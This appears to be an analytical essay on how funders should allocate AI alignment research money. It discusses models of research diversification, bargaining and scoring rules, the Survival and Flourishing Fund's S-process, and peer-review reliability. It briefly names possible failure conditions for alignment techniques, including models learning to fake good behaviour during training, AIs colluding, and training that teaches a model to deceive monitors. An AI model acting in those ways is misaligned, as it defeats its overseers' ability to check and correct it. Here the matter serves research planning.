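Kitcher's example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move the continents, yet a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea. Kitcher thought their persistence was good for geology, even if it was unreasonable. A funder can likewise pay for an approach that it expects to fail.

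Kitcher argued that ambition could make researchers divide themselves up like this. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. A method then becomes less attractive as more people use it. In the example above, people stop switching when 77 are on the likelier method and 23 on the other, which gives the community a 78% chance of solving the problem. Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that science already has a prize of this kind, because all the credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first.

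In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011), Muldoon and Weisberg object that these results depend on researchers knowing far too much. They simulated 500 researchers choosing between an easier and a harder project, and limited how far each could see, and so how many colleagues. With full information, the simulation matched the earlier models. When researchers could see only half the full distance, most of them chose the easier project, and when they could see less than about 30% of it, nobody worked on the harder one. Giving researchers different beliefs about how hard the projects were had a smaller effect, misplacing between 1% and 12% of them. Muldoon and Weisberg think the priority rule would make the crowding worse by drawing still more people to the favourite.

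A large funder is better placed than these simulated researchers because it can see its own grants and ask other funders about theirs, though it may know much less about unpublished work inside AI companies. It can also move people between approaches directly. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that institutions inside and outside science, along with individual incentives, help determine how researchers divide among approaches. Grants probably matter more than prizes in alignment because Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the philanthropic money.

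A more serious objection is that Kitcher's chemists can recognize a correct answer, while alignment researchers often will not be able to. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that they have to demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do, which a long run of successful tests does not establish. In the example with A and B, 44% is the chance that at least one approach works. If developers can use only one and cannot tell which works, they will choose A and have a 30% chance of success, which is worse than if the funder had put everything on A. Splitting the money keeps its advantage only if developers can tell which approach works or can use both at once.

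Funders can't rely on competition for credit to get findings checked. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) points out that Strevens's defence of the priority rule, which gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first, assumes that findings replicate, even though the rule discourages people from checking whether they do. A funder that spreads its money therefore also needs to pay for replication.

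### Giving up too soon

A field can start with a good spread of approaches and lose it. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example with four medical researchers. They put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each works on the treatment that looks better to them. The new treatment is better, but both researchers who try it get mildly discouraging results. Once all four hear these results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody tries the new treatment again, and work on the old one reveals nothing about the new one, so the mistake is permanent. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard her colleague's result, she would have stayed above 50% and run another trial.

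Zollman then simulated larger groups. When each researcher heard from only two neighbours, the group found the better treatment more often than when everyone heard from everyone, but it took longer.

The effect is fragile. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) reran the model with other settings. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. With 51% for the new treatment, limiting communication improved the group's chance of getting the right answer by only about 2 percentage points, and from 53% upwards it made no difference. Limiting communication also helped less in large groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the sparse group was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

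Rosenstock and colleagues warn against inferring that Zollman's effect appears in a real field, because nobody can measure a real field in the model's terms. Alignment seems to fit the effect because it is a small field with noisy evidence, but one of the model's settings is how much better the better theory is, which is what the researchers are trying to find out. Rosenstock and colleagues do accept a more general result across the models, that communities do better if some members keep working on a rival approach for a while. In a related model, Wu finds that a group whose members always follow the best available solution can get stuck with a poor one.

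Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, caution that the mechanisms that keep rival approaches going can also delay agreement on a theory that works. A funder can limit the delay by giving a team with bad early results enough money for one more serious attempt, with an end date fixed in advance. This doesn't require teams to communicate less with each other. The move away from sparse autoencoders in interpretability may have been a sound judgement or the kind of premature abandonment Zollman describes, and keeping a couple of teams working on them would cost little.

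What researchers tell each other also matters. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated two groups weighing whether burning things release a substance called phlogiston or take up oxygen. One group measured gas and the other measured mass. When they shared only what they expected under each theory, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the mass group favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups chose oxygen. Oversight and interpretability researchers also look at different evidence, so they could read each other's results for years and still back different approaches. That keeps the field varied but slows the spread of a correct verdict.

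### Which alignment techniques fail together?

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that verification, guardrails on running systems and alignment during training each miss important kinds of failure. That is a reason to use several protections at once, but only if they miss different kinds. Dung and Mai (2025) investigate whether they do in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together.

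Dung and Mai chose seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might defeat one, then worked through all the combinations using arguments and published findings. They ran no experiments and call the analysis highly exploratory. The techniques are:

- **RLHF** (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- **RLAIF**, which replaces or supplements those ratings with ones from an AI that follows written principles.
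- **Weak-to-strong generalisation**, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate**, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering**, an interpretability method that finds and alters internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI**, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification**, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then uses the results to train a stronger one.

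In the table, a cross means the condition could defeat the technique. A question mark means either that Dung and Mai leave the matter open or that their own table and text are inconsistent.

| Technique | Developers won't accept the cost | Extreme or sudden gains in capability | Models learn early to fake good behaviour | AIs collude | Narrow bad training spreads | Judging is no easier than doing | Good behaviour fails to carry over |
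|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | × | × | – | × | × | × |
| RLAIF | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Weak-to-strong | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Debate | ? | × | – | × | × | × | × |
| Representation engineering | – | – | × | – | – | – | × |
| Scientist AI | × | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | × | – | ? | ? | – | – | × |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but all three fail under nearly the same conditions. Dividing money among them would be close to the case in the earlier example where B succeeds only where A does.

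Debate and representation engineering overlap much less. Together they would cover almost everything except the danger that good behaviour in training fails to carry over. Cost can't be counted this way, because adding a cheap technique does not make an expensive one cheaper. Dung and Mai want much more research on whether the two can work together. As far as they knew, nobody had built debate into a leading model.

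They also recommend public funding for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because they find the fewest weaknesses in these techniques and companies have little commercial reason to adopt them. The case for iterated amplification is shaky, because their table lists two weaknesses for it and their text lists four. Last, they recommend research on how good behaviour carries over to new situations, a weak point for six of the seven techniques. Resolution's founders are working on the same question, so the analysis supports the founders' choice of problem, though not necessarily their method.

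Counting the crosses two techniques share in Dung and Mai's table doesn't measure how correlated their failures are. Two techniques that share five very unlikely weaknesses may fail together less often than two that share one likely weakness. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, control and safety evaluations, which they consider promising because they differ so much from the seven techniques they compared. A funder therefore can't use the table to decide how to divide money between oversight and theory. But their reasoning does apply to that choice: a less reliable technique can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances.

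### The case for concentrating

Some research achieves almost nothing until enough people work on it. Kitcher also considered methods whose chance of success rises slowly at first, quickly once enough people have joined, and slowly again near its limit. If each of two methods needs less than half of the available researchers to reach its full potential, the community should split between them. If each needs all of them or more, half the researchers will achieve at most half of a method's potential, so the community should back the better one.

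No alignment approach described so far seems to need the whole field's money. Even Resolution's record grant is less than a sixth of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. At this scale, the need for critical mass is a reason to fund several complete teams instead of many incomplete ones. Kitcher noticed that one person who leaves a popular method cannot reach critical mass on an unpopular one, so everybody stays. His remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole group. A funder can do the same by paying for a full team at once.

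Short timelines make a stronger argument. In Kitcher's model of two rival theories, dividing the researchers delays the benefit until one theory has overcome its problems and the other has not. Dividing is better if

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Here q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each theory is true, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems. u₁ is the value of backing the right theory from the start, and u₂ is the smaller value of settling the matter later. If the chances are 60% and 40% and p is 50%, dividing is better as long as u₂ is more than 40% of u₁. If the chances are 80% and 20%, dividing cannot be better. So urgency justifies concentrating on one approach when it is already well ahead, but the camps disagree about whether any approach is.

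Urgency can also favour spreading money, because a team's returns diminish sooner when time is short. A team with six months left cannot usefully spend ten times the money, so the surplus does more good elsewhere. A funder in a hurry can drop the slow approaches and still back several fast ones.

Approaches may also harm each other. If work on B lowers A's chance in the original example from 30% to 25%, the split gives 40% even with independent successes, and no longer has an advantage. Dung and Mai describe a plausible case. Using representation engineering in training may teach a model to deceive more effectively, which could make other people's monitors less useful. This is a good reason to avoid a particular combination or to keep a detector out of training, but it doesn't justify abandoning all but one approach.

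Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, gives a more general reason to be selective. He expects advanced AI to end in either great benefit or catastrophe, with little in between. Ignoring a research programme that would have worked causes some delay, but pursuing one that unexpectedly fails could lead people to build an unsafe system they believe is safe. He concludes that, all else equal, researchers should rather risk ignoring a good programme than risk pursuing a bad one.

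A funder who neglects a good approach may cause more than a delay. Companies are building more capable systems now, and if they don't wait for a method that works, the neglected approach may have been the one that would have prevented a catastrophe. Funding a bad approach is less dangerous than relying on it, because further research may expose the failure before anyone uses the method.

Worley's own examples show how much his rule depends on all else being equal. By that rule, he finds it safer to design alignment methods on the assumption that advanced AI will have no mind. But he recommends assuming that it will have one, because he thinks methods that work only on algorithms and behaviour are unlikely to succeed. Approaches that compete for funding also differ in their chances of success.

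His argument works better as a warning about picking winners. Suppose a failed approach has a 10% chance of looking convincing. The chance of a convincing failure is 6% if all the money goes to A, but about 14% if the money is split and everything is independent, because either approach can mislead people. Worley discusses a similar bias, the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best is likely to be one people have overestimated. A funder that spreads its money should therefore keep some back to test whichever approach appears to have won.

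Not every funder needs to diversify, because the division of money across the whole field matters more than how any one funder divides its own. Coefficient Giving has to spread its money because it is large enough to exhaust the best opportunities in one approach. A foundation with $2 million usually does better to look for the place where the next dollar does the most good, and may give everything to one neglected team. To find that team, it has to know what everyone else is funding, but many of the figures in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* are guesses.

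## How can judgements made on different scales set one budget?

A funder that spreads its money across approaches still has to decide how much each one gets. It can ask the camps to rate projects, but they will answer on different scales. If an oversight researcher and a theorist rate two different projects 8 out of 10, the projects need not be equally good. Different rules for turning these ratings into a budget can also produce very different budgets from the same ratings.

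Take an invented example with ten units of money and two camps. Project A builds monitors, and camp 1 favours it. Project B proves theorems, and camp 2 favours it. Project C tests the theorists' predictions on current models, and both camps like it moderately. Each camp scores the good that one unit of money would do:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Camp 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

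To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the tenth unit does as much good as the first. If the funder splits the money equally between A and B, each camp gets 5 by its own scores. If everything goes to C, each camp gets 6. Both camps therefore prefer C to the split.

### Adding the scores

The simplest rule is to add the camps' scores and fund the project with the highest total. Spending ten units on A scores 10 with camp 1 and 0 with camp 2, for a total of 10. B also totals 10. C scores 6 with each camp, for a total of 12, so the rule funds C.

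Now suppose camp 2 marks out of a hundred instead, giving B 100 and C 60. Its opinions haven't changed, but B now totals 100 and C only 6 + 60 = 66, so B gets all the money and camp 1 gets nothing. Even a much smaller change of scale would put B ahead, as long as it multiplied camp 2's original scores by more than one and a half.

Adding scores assumes that a point means the same thing to every camp. A camp can easily game the total by marking generously, and the others then have to do the same or lose influence. Fixed limits on scores help only partly. Even on the Long-Term Future Fund's scale of −5 to +5, a manager who uses the whole range moves the average more than one who mostly scores near the middle.

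### Standardising first

The funder can rescale the scores before adding them, so that each camp's lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Camp 2's 10 and 6 turn back into 1 and 0.6, and C wins again. C also wins under another common method, which subtracts the camp's average from each of its scores and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

Both methods assume that every camp has the same amount at stake. If camp 2 hardly cares which project wins, it might score A at 0.500, B at 0.520 and C at 0.512. Rescaling turns these into 0, 1 and 0.6, as if the choice mattered a great deal to that camp.

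Standardised scores also depend on which other projects are in the round. Suppose someone submits a project D, which camp 2 considers worthless and camp 1 considers harmful, scoring it −1. Neither camp wants to fund D, but camp 1's scores now run from −1 to 1, so rescaling them gives A 1, B 0.5 and C 0.8. Adding camp 2's scores gives B 1.5 and C 1.4, so B takes the whole budget. An unscrupulous member of camp 2 could arrange for someone to submit D, but this could just as easily happen by accident, since some camps do think some alignment work is harmful.

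Reviewers can also exploit division by the standard deviation. In a round with 100 applications, an honest reviewer whose scores run evenly from 0 to 1 gives the favourite a standardised score of about 1.7, but a reviewer who gives the favourite 1 and everything else 0 raises that score to almost 10.

### Averaging the camps' probabilities

If the camps agree on which outcome matters, the funder can ask them for probabilities instead of scores. Suppose the scores in the example are the percentage points by which one unit of money lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Averaging the two camps' estimates gives 0.5 points each for A and B and 0.6 for C, so C ranks first.

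The arithmetic is the same as for adding, but the numbers are now estimates of how much each unit lowers the chance of catastrophe, so there is a limit to how far a camp can exaggerate. Camp 2 can no longer multiply its figures by ten, because ten units on B would then lower that chance by 100 percentage points, which is possible only if catastrophe was otherwise certain. Smaller exaggerations still work. For example, if camp 2 claims 1.3 points per unit for B instead of 1, B's average rises to 0.65 and it beats C. Forecasting tournaments discourage this by scoring people once the answer is known, but that isn't possible here because nobody will ever observe how far one grant lowered the chance of a catastrophe.

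Even if both camps report their estimates honestly, the funder still has to choose how to average them. Suppose one camp gives a theory programme a 50% chance of success and the other gives it 0.1%. The ordinary average is about 25%. Many forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3%, roughly an eighth as much.

The result also depends on when the funder averages the camps' estimates. Suppose camp 1 thinks there is a 90% chance that future models will resemble present ones, and a 90% chance that a monitor will work if they do. Camp 2 puts both at 10%. Their overall estimates are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If the funder averages each question separately and then multiplies, it gets 50% × 50% = 25%. Whoever writes the questionnaire can therefore change the answer by splitting a question in two. It is safer to let each camp finish its own calculation and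 average only the results, because a camp's beliefs about different steps are often connected.

### Giving each camp its own share

In 2016 Open Philanthropy coined the term "worldview diversification" for putting substantial money behind each of several worldviews that a funder finds plausible. An alignment funder would do this by fixing each camp's share of the budget and spending it on whatever that camp thinks best. Nobody then has to compare the camps' scales, and a camp can't increase its share by inflating its scores.

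In the example, equal shares put five units on A and five on B. Each camp gets 5, although both could have had 6. They will not necessarily correct this themselves, because each does better if the other one pays for C:

| | Camp 2 spends its share on B | Camp 2 spends its share on C |
|---|---|---|
| Camp 1 spends its share on A | 5 for each | 8 for camp 1, 3 for camp 2 |
| Camp 1 spends its share on C | 3 for camp 1, 8 for camp 2 | 6 for each |

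Camp 1 gains by spending its own share on A, whatever camp 2 does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it gives each camp a reason to hide its interest in projects that others might pay for. Camps with separate shares are most likely to neglect work that several of them like a little, such as shared software or replications.

The rule also assumes that one camp's spending does not damage what another cares about. If camp 1 thought B was harmful and scored it at −0.5, camp 2 spending its half of the money on B would, by camp 1's scores, undo half the good done by camp 1's half.

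### Bargaining

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that finds C without comparing the camps' scales. First establish what each camp would get if they failed to agree. Then choose the budget that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback. Suppose the funder would give nobody anything without an agreement, so the fallback is zero for both:

| Budget | Sum | Sum if camp 2's scores are ten times larger | Product | Product if camp 2's scores are ten times larger |
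|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All on B | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Half on A, half on B | 10 | 55 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 50 = 250 |
| All on C | 12 | 66 | 6 × 6 = 36 | 6 × 60 = 360 |

Larger scores from camp 2 multiply every product by ten, so C stays in front.

The result does depend on the fallback, which is what each camp gets if talks fail. If the fallback is equal shares, C still wins, with a gain of 1 for each camp. But suppose the funder has traditionally given camp 1 seven units and camp 2 three, and will do so again if they can't agree. Camp 1 would now refuse to put everything on C, because it would get 6 instead of 7. The Nash solution puts 3.75 units on A and 6.25 on C. Camp 1 gets 3.75 + 0.6 × 6.25 = 7.5, and camp 2 gets 0.6 × 6.25 = 3.75. Both do better than under the fallback, but camp 1 gets twice as much as camp 2 because of a traditional split that may have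 had no good reason behind it. A funder who uses this rule should therefore choose the fallback as carefully as the budget.

A camp can still gain by lying about how much it likes one project compared with another. If the fallback is again zero and camp 2 says that C is worth only 0.45 to it, the rule moves about 0.9 units from C to B to compensate. Camp 2 then gets about 6.4 by its true values, instead of 6, and camp 1 gets about 5.5. Lying is risky, though, because if camp 2 claims that C is worth only 0.3, the rule returns to splitting the money between A and B, and camp 2 gets 5.

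In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people who are unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. If the delegates represent camps instead and the majority decides, a camp 1 with 55 of 100 delegates can put the whole budget on A. Bostrom's remedy was for delegates to bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. Camp 1 would then expect 55% of 10, or 5.5, from insisting on A, and camp 2 would expect 4.5 from insisting on B, so both would rather agree on C. But someone still has to decide how many delegates each camp gets, and if the delegates are real people, camp 1's might realize they have enough votes to win and refuse to bargain.

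### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used a working version of some of these ideas since 2019. Its S-process, short for "simulation process", mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes most of the procedure:

1. Tallinn has a group of evaluators, called recommenders, who often see the world quite differently.
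2. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding.
3. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct the next dollar.
5. A program simulates the spending under many different divisions of the money among recommenders.
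6. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that participants in the simulation take turns giving money to whichever remaining opportunity they value most. A recommender's curves therefore affect only the order in which that recommender places each dollar. If camp 2's recommender multiplied every curve by ten, the allocation would not change.

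The process is close to giving each camp its own share and has the same weakness. In the example, one recommender would keep choosing A and the other would keep choosing B, so C would get nothing. Diminishing returns help a little. If the value of the next unit on A or B fell steadily from 1 to zero over ten units, each recommender would stop after four units and put the fifth on C. Both would still gain if each moved one more unit to C, because each would lose about 0.65 and gain 1.2 from the two extra units there.

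The fund partly remedies this with a simulated participant called the Synthetic Mean Recommender. It directs its own money using an average of all the recommenders' curves, weighted so that each person has equal influence. In the example, its averages would be 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C, so it would fund C.

Some of the 2025 results follow this pattern. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, received $243,000 from human recommenders across all three of the round's groups and $676,000 from the synthetic recommender. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established and pessimistic AI safety organisation, received $1.6 million. One group of three recommenders directed 97% of that, and the synthetic recommender added nothing. These figures don't show exactly how either organisation scored in the average, because the synthetic recommender would also have given nothing to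 a project that others had already funded well.

The 2025 round had twelve recommenders. Six worked on a main track, three on a track concerned with fairness and three on one concerned with freedom. The fund had published estimates of what each track would direct:

| Track | Estimate | Money directed |
|---|---|---|
| Main | $6M–$12M | $14.97M |
| Fairness | $2M–$4M | $1.8M |
| Freedom | $2M–$4M | $13.99M |
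| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | $3.58M |

The two special tracks had equal numbers of recommenders and equal estimates, yet one directed almost eight times as much money as the other. Track names were also a poor guide to what recommenders funded. Applications aimed at freedom alone received only $1.11 million, so most of the Freedom Track recommenders' money went to other applications. The fund noted that recommenders had crossed the boundaries between tracks so much that the distinctions meant less.

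Encouragingly for alignment, quite different kinds of research got money. METR, which tests what AI models can do, received $548,000. Timaeus, an interpretability group, received $276,000, and CORAL, a mathematical theory group, received $140,000. Recommenders from at least two tracks supported each group. But the same round also funded biosecurity, journalism and policy work, so it was not a test of how to divide an alignment budget.

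### Does the S-process choose well?

There is little evidence about outcomes. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, its first S-process round distributed about $2 million in late 2019, and the 2025 round came to almost $35 million. This suggests that Tallinn still thinks the process is worth using, but it doesn't show how much the grants achieved or whether another method would have chosen better ones.

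The most detailed assessment is *SFF is very suboptimal*, by a recommender in the 2026 round who guesses that the grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system could have achieved with the same budget. This is one participant's impression, based partly on past rounds because Tallinn had not yet decided the 2026 grants. The recommender likes the basic idea of several recommenders competing for the funder's confidence, and objects mainly to how the fund carries it out.

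One of these objections concerns the curves. An experienced recommender had drawn curves that gave no value to funding beyond $1.7 million for any applicant, and changed some of them after the author disagreed. A commenter who thought they might be that recommender replied that the figure had made more sense in context, but agreed with the criticism overall. This is worrying because the program treats a curve as a precise statement of what someone believes, so a misunderstanding about how to draw one can move hundreds of thousands of dollars without anyone having changed their mind about a project.

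Recommenders also had little time. The fund asked them for about 30 hours, but Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four rounds, has sometimes spent several times that. The 2026 round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, though the fund's operators pointed out that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50. Mowshowitz accepted the specific criticisms but still thinks well of the process.

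Mowshowitz also notes that a single curve has to express many conflicting considerations. An interpretability project might get a low value because the recommender expects it to fail, expects someone else to pay for it, or thinks the team is already too large. A funder would draw different conclusions from each of these reasons, but can't tell from the curve which one applies.

Participants can game the S-process much as they can game separate shares, by leaving a popular project for others to fund. Mowshowitz thinks it would be obvious if anyone tried this, which would defeat the purpose. That is plausible in a group of twelve people who talk to each other and hope Tallinn will trust them again, but it would be less reassuring in a larger group.

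Lightcone Commons, the newer platform built on the S-process, faces the same problem among funders. Its *The commons without the tragedy* notes that donors want to go last, because whatever others pay for leaves them more money for the things that only they care about. The platform therefore divides the cost of a shared project in proportion to each participant's budget. Suppose two participants with equal budgets want to fund a project, one up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000. They pay $50,000 each towards the first $100,000, and the more enthusiastic one pays the last $50,000. If the less enthusiastic one had pretended not to care, the other would have paid the full $150,000. *Lightcone Commons* explains that participants can see each other's priorities by default. This makes such pretending harder to hide, though it can't reveal an interest that someone never wrote down.

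### Who sets the weights?

Every rule needs weights, even if they are equal. The effect of a weight depends on the rule. For the original example, with standardised scores and a fallback of zero:

| Camp 1's weight | Separate shares | Adding weighted scores | Weighted Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5.5 on A, 4.5 on B | 10 on C | 10 on C |
| 70% | 7 on A, 3 on B | 10 on A | 2.5 on A, 7.5 on C |
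| 90% | 9 on A, 1 on B | 10 on A | 7.5 on A, 2.5 on C |

With separate shares, every change in the weights moves some money. With adding, the budget stays the same until a camp's weight passes 60%, and then its favourite gets all of it. Bargaining keeps the whole budget on C up to the same point and then moves money gradually. So before anyone argues over whether a camp's weight should be 45% or 55%, the funder should check whether the difference would change the budget.

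Tallinn sets the weights in the S-process, and *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* describes the recommenders as competing to convince the funder. On Lightcone Commons, several funders each set weights for their own money, so the richest have the most say. Neither arrangement has a neutral judge. A funder who can't compare a proof with a monitor has to compare the researchers behind them instead.

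Judging advisers may be easier than judging the research. A funder can ask whether an adviser admits mistakes, answers objections and makes predictions that turn out right, without mastering the research itself. But funders may give too much weight to people who argue well or already share their views. A funder with strong opinions about AI will probably find one camp's advisers more sensible because of the same opinions that outside advice was meant to check.

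### How many camps are there?

Equal weights are less fair than they look, because they depend on how the funder counts camps. Suppose it recognises oversight, interpretability and theory, and gives each a third. If interpretability researchers then persuade it that the pragmatists and those who favour ambitious reverse-engineering are separate camps, there are four equal shares and interpretability gets half the money. Bargaining has the same flaw. If camp 1 in the example splits into two delegations with identical views, the Nash solution moves about 1.7 units from C to A. Camp 1 then gets 6.7 instead of 6, and camp 2 falls to 5.

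One defence is to require that when a camp splits, its parts share its old weight. This removes the reward for splitting, but it gives the first list of camps a lasting effect. The funder could instead group advisers by how they rank actual proposals. Two factions that would fund nearly the same projects don't need separate votes, even if they identify as different camps.

Recognising too few camps is also a problem, because a minority view inside a large camp may never reach the funder if the camp's representatives average it away before they submit anything. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has dealt with a similar problem by giving some concerns their own evaluators. It created the fairness and freedom tracks in 2024, according to its *S-Process Tracks*. For 2026 it planned separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to support work that earlier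 rounds might have passed over. A funder could appoint evaluators for a neglected alignment approach in the same way, although these tracks and rounds cover causes and values rather than research methods.

Choosing the recommenders also sets the weights. The Synthetic Mean Recommender gives every recommender equal influence, so adding a thirteenth from one camp would give that camp more weight without anyone deciding it deserved more.

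### Should weights follow track record?

It seems natural to give more weight to camps that have been right. When both camps have forecast the same event, a standard way to do this is to multiply each camp's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescale so the weights add up to 100%.

Suppose the camps start with equal weights and forecast whether a monitor will still work on next year's models. Camp 1 says 80% and camp 2 says 40%. If the monitor works, the weights become 67% and 33%. If it fails, they become 25% and 75%. Under the adding rule, either result would move all ten units out of C after a single forecast. With separate shares, success would move only 1.7 units and failure 2.5. A funder that wants weights to follow evidence should therefore avoid rules under which a small change in weight can move the whole budget.

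Forecasts can help set one budget only if the camps agree on what they are forecasting, and they often disagree even about what has already happened. A pragmatist may count sparse autoencoders as a failed bet, while someone who favours ambitious interpretability may call them a useful first attempt. Theorists can fairly say that their main claims concern systems nobody has built yet. If the funder scores only what it can check this year, it will favour oversight research, whose results arrive soonest, whether or not it will matter most later.

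Money also helps to create a track record, since a camp with a large budget publishes more and a camp that receives almost nothing can't show that it deserved better. Past approval is a poor substitute for results. On Lightcone Commons, some people can make small grants immediately, and if evaluators later recommend money for the same project, the platform uses that money to refill the original grantor's budget. This helps projects get funded quickly, but it rewards grantors for spotting projects that other evaluators will like, which would tend to reinforce the views evaluators already share.

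A reasonable compromise is to let only part of each camp's funding depend on its record. The funder could guarantee every serious camp enough for at least one full team, and divide the rest according to each camp's record on forecasts that the camps accepted as fair before they knew the answers.

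## How well do expert reviewers pick research?

No rule for dividing a budget will work well if the judgements it relies on carry little information. Most alignment funders rely on some form of peer review, in which researchers assess proposals from others in their field. Research councils have used it for decades, and a few have let outsiders test it. Most of these tests come from American medical research.

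### Would a second panel choose the same proposals?

In the classic test, from 1981, the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole and the statistician Gary Simon took 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already judged, half of them successful, and sent them to new, equally qualified reviewers. The Coles concluded that a second group would reverse perhaps 25 to 30% of the decisions, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They thought reviewers had respectable reasons to disagree, such as how much priority they gave to the subject, and did not blame unfairness. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* summarises later studies in which the choice of reviewers changed the decision for 17 to 35% of proposals.

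NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has run the same kind of test on finished papers. In 2014 its organisers gave about 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of them (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 10% of submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, 2023). Most of the agreement was about rejections. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they disagree on 23%, each rejects nearly half the papers the other accepts. A finished paper ought to be easier to judge than a proposal, because it already contains the results.

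*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reported the bleakest result. The team copied the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree at all in their scores or their written comments. One cause was that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses, though each reviewer was consistent, as a member of the team told Hamilton (2018) in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported that discussion brought members of a panel closer to agreement but did not bring separate panels closer to each other.

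There is a catch, which is that the NIH had funded all 25 of those applications. Researchers usually measure agreement by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals:

r = V(proposals) / (V(proposals) + V(everything else))

If every proposal is good, the numerator of this fraction is close to zero, and so is r, however careful the reviewers are. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities, reliability was above 0.6. But the narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because in another experiment 412 scientists agreed very little when they scored 48 NIH proposals, half of which the agency had turned down.

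The largest recent study is Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, which analyses 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average reviewer was 0.57 points away from the mean score for the application. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging several reviews helps, and a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of n of them:

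r(n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With four or five reviews per application, as was typical at the three smaller funders, reliability is between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the funder with the most consistent reviewers would need eight reviews per application, and the one with the least consistent would need fourteen. Alignment funders could not get that many reviews for more than a few proposals if only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate the ambitious ones.

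The UK's Alignment Project kept about one in eight applications at its screening stage. If its screeners were as reliable as the Norwegian panels, and scores followed a bell curve, a second group of screeners would have kept only about 36 to 46% of the applications the first group kept. If the second group had picked at random, it would have kept about 12.5% of them.

More expertise might not fix this. Hesselberg and colleagues expected hand-picked specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists' disagreement was higher by about 15% of the average. In an earlier American study, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund weak applications 81 to 82% of the time, but agreed on the best ones only 33 to 35% of the time. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often. Part of the gap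 between weak and strong applications arose because only scores from 1.0 to 1.9 on a five-point scale counted as fundable, so a small difference in scores could move a strong application across that cutoff. A funder has the same problem at its own cutoff, though, and can trust its reviewers more when they call a proposal bad than when they rank two good ones.

### Do better scores lead to better research?

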